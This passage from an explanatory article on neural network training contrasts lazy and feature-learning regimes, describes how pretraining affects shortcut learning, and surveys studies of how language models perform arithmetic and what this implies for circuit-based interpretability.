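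A lazily fine-tuned model is also a very different kernel machine from a lazy network that starts from random weights, because its kernel already contains the features produced by pretraining. Lim and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-18 trained to tell cats from dogs, using a training set in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, its kernel was better aligned with a shortcut based on colour than with the correct labels, and its predictions relied on the shortcut. After pretraining on photographs that included many cats and dogs, both results were reversed. But pretraining doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts, since the network that relied on backgrounds in the bird photographs was pretrained too.

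The lower bound by Mohamadi and colleagues doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because it assumes a kernel that treats all symbols alike. If pretraining has placed numbers on a circle, a fixed kernel built on those features might learn modular addition from part of the addition table, as the Gaussian kernel did once Mallinar and colleagues had supplied the circular order. Lazy fine-tuning can put an existing mechanism to a new use, but it can't build the necessary features if they are missing.

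### How language models do arithmetic

If pretraining changes features as much as these arguments suggest, arithmetic is a natural place to look for compact algorithms, because training text contains many sums and a short rule covers all of them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues instead found what they call a bag of heuristics. In several language models, they identified a sparse set of neurons that mattered for simple arithmetic. Each responded to a particular numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers associated with that pattern.

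Such rules can combine to pick out the correct answer. Suppose a model is given 47 + 38. One neuron might raise the scores of all answers from 80 to 89, and another the scores of all answers ending in 5. Each neuron also supports wrong answers, but only 85 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the neurons and concluded that the combined heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy. They also found that heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training, so the models didn't start with a different mechanism and replace it later.

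Other work found more structure in similar models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line for overall size. They proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock, the method Zhong and colleagues had found in small transformers, and supported this with interventions. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, described parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one estimating the sum and another determining its last digit.

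These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads a circle with a period of 10 responds to a last digit, and a neuron that reads the straight part of the helix responds to a range. Each looks like a heuristic on its own. Whether the whole counts as an algorithm depends on which combinations of numbers the neurons cover. If the ranges and digits fit together for every pair of numbers, the whole has a short description and the model should be right on every pair. If the neurons cover only the combinations that were common in training, the description grows with each combination added and the model fails on those left out. High accuracy on small numbers can't distinguish these cases.

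The helix is also some of the clearest evidence that pretraining changes features. A model's embeddings start out random, so the circular order has to come from training. Evidence from Nikankin and colleagues suggests that the same models use many of their learned features in partial rules, so feature learning does not guarantee that a model will combine its features into one complete procedure.

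A likely reason language models settle on heuristics is their training objective. A network trained only on modular addition can lower its loss further only by improving its addition, and weight decay then favours solutions with smaller weights among those that fit. A language model has to use its weights for everything in its training text. Once a set of heuristics gets most common sums right, the remaining errors add very little to the total loss, so training does little to replace the heuristics with a rule. This would also explain why small transformers trained on one task find cleaner algorithms than much larger language models. But all of these studies examined models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 add.

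### Different regimes in different directions

A single model may learn some things lazily and others by changing its features. The diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues already behaved this way, since training changed the kernel much more for some inputs than for others. The scaling model of Bordelon and colleagues suggests a similar division for larger networks. In it, the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks roughly as e^(−λT), with

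T = t + γt^(2−χ),

where γ is the speed at which features change and χ is the exponent of the loss curve. The first term is what a lazy network would achieve, and the second comes from feature learning.

For s = 0.4, the power in the second term is about 1.43. With γ = 1/8 and constant factors ignored, the two terms are equal at t = 128. The network learns directions with large eigenvalues before then, mostly using its initial features. By t = 10,000, feature learning accounts for 87% of T, so the slow directions depend mainly on changed features, and calling the whole network either lazy or feature-learning would be wrong for one of the two groups.

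This would matter for attempts to find circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular computation. When features have changed, as in the modular addition networks, a few neurons or directions can perform a computation that researchers can isolate and test. Lazy learning produces the same improvement through tiny coordinated changes to very many weights, so there may be no smaller mechanism to find.

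Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that a trained network resolves the structure in its data only down to some level of detail and treats many finer directions as irrelevant fluctuations. Gaps between kernel eigenvalues may be one sign of that level. Interpretability tools also impose a level of detail. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's hidden values as combinations of a few recurring patterns, may find one pattern for "scientist" when it is small and separate ones for Einstein and Turing when it is larger. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a tool's level of detail should match the one the network has learned, and they want guarantees on how much the discarded details can affect the output.

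If regimes do differ between directions, the details that a circuit leaves unexplained need not be noise. A circuit might explain 95% of the variance in a model's outputs while the remaining 5% consists of lazily learned corrections for particular training examples. Researchers could test for this by removing the circuit and checking whether similarity to the training data predicts what remains. Such corrections would mostly improve answers on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones they could change the output in ways researchers would not expect from the circuit.
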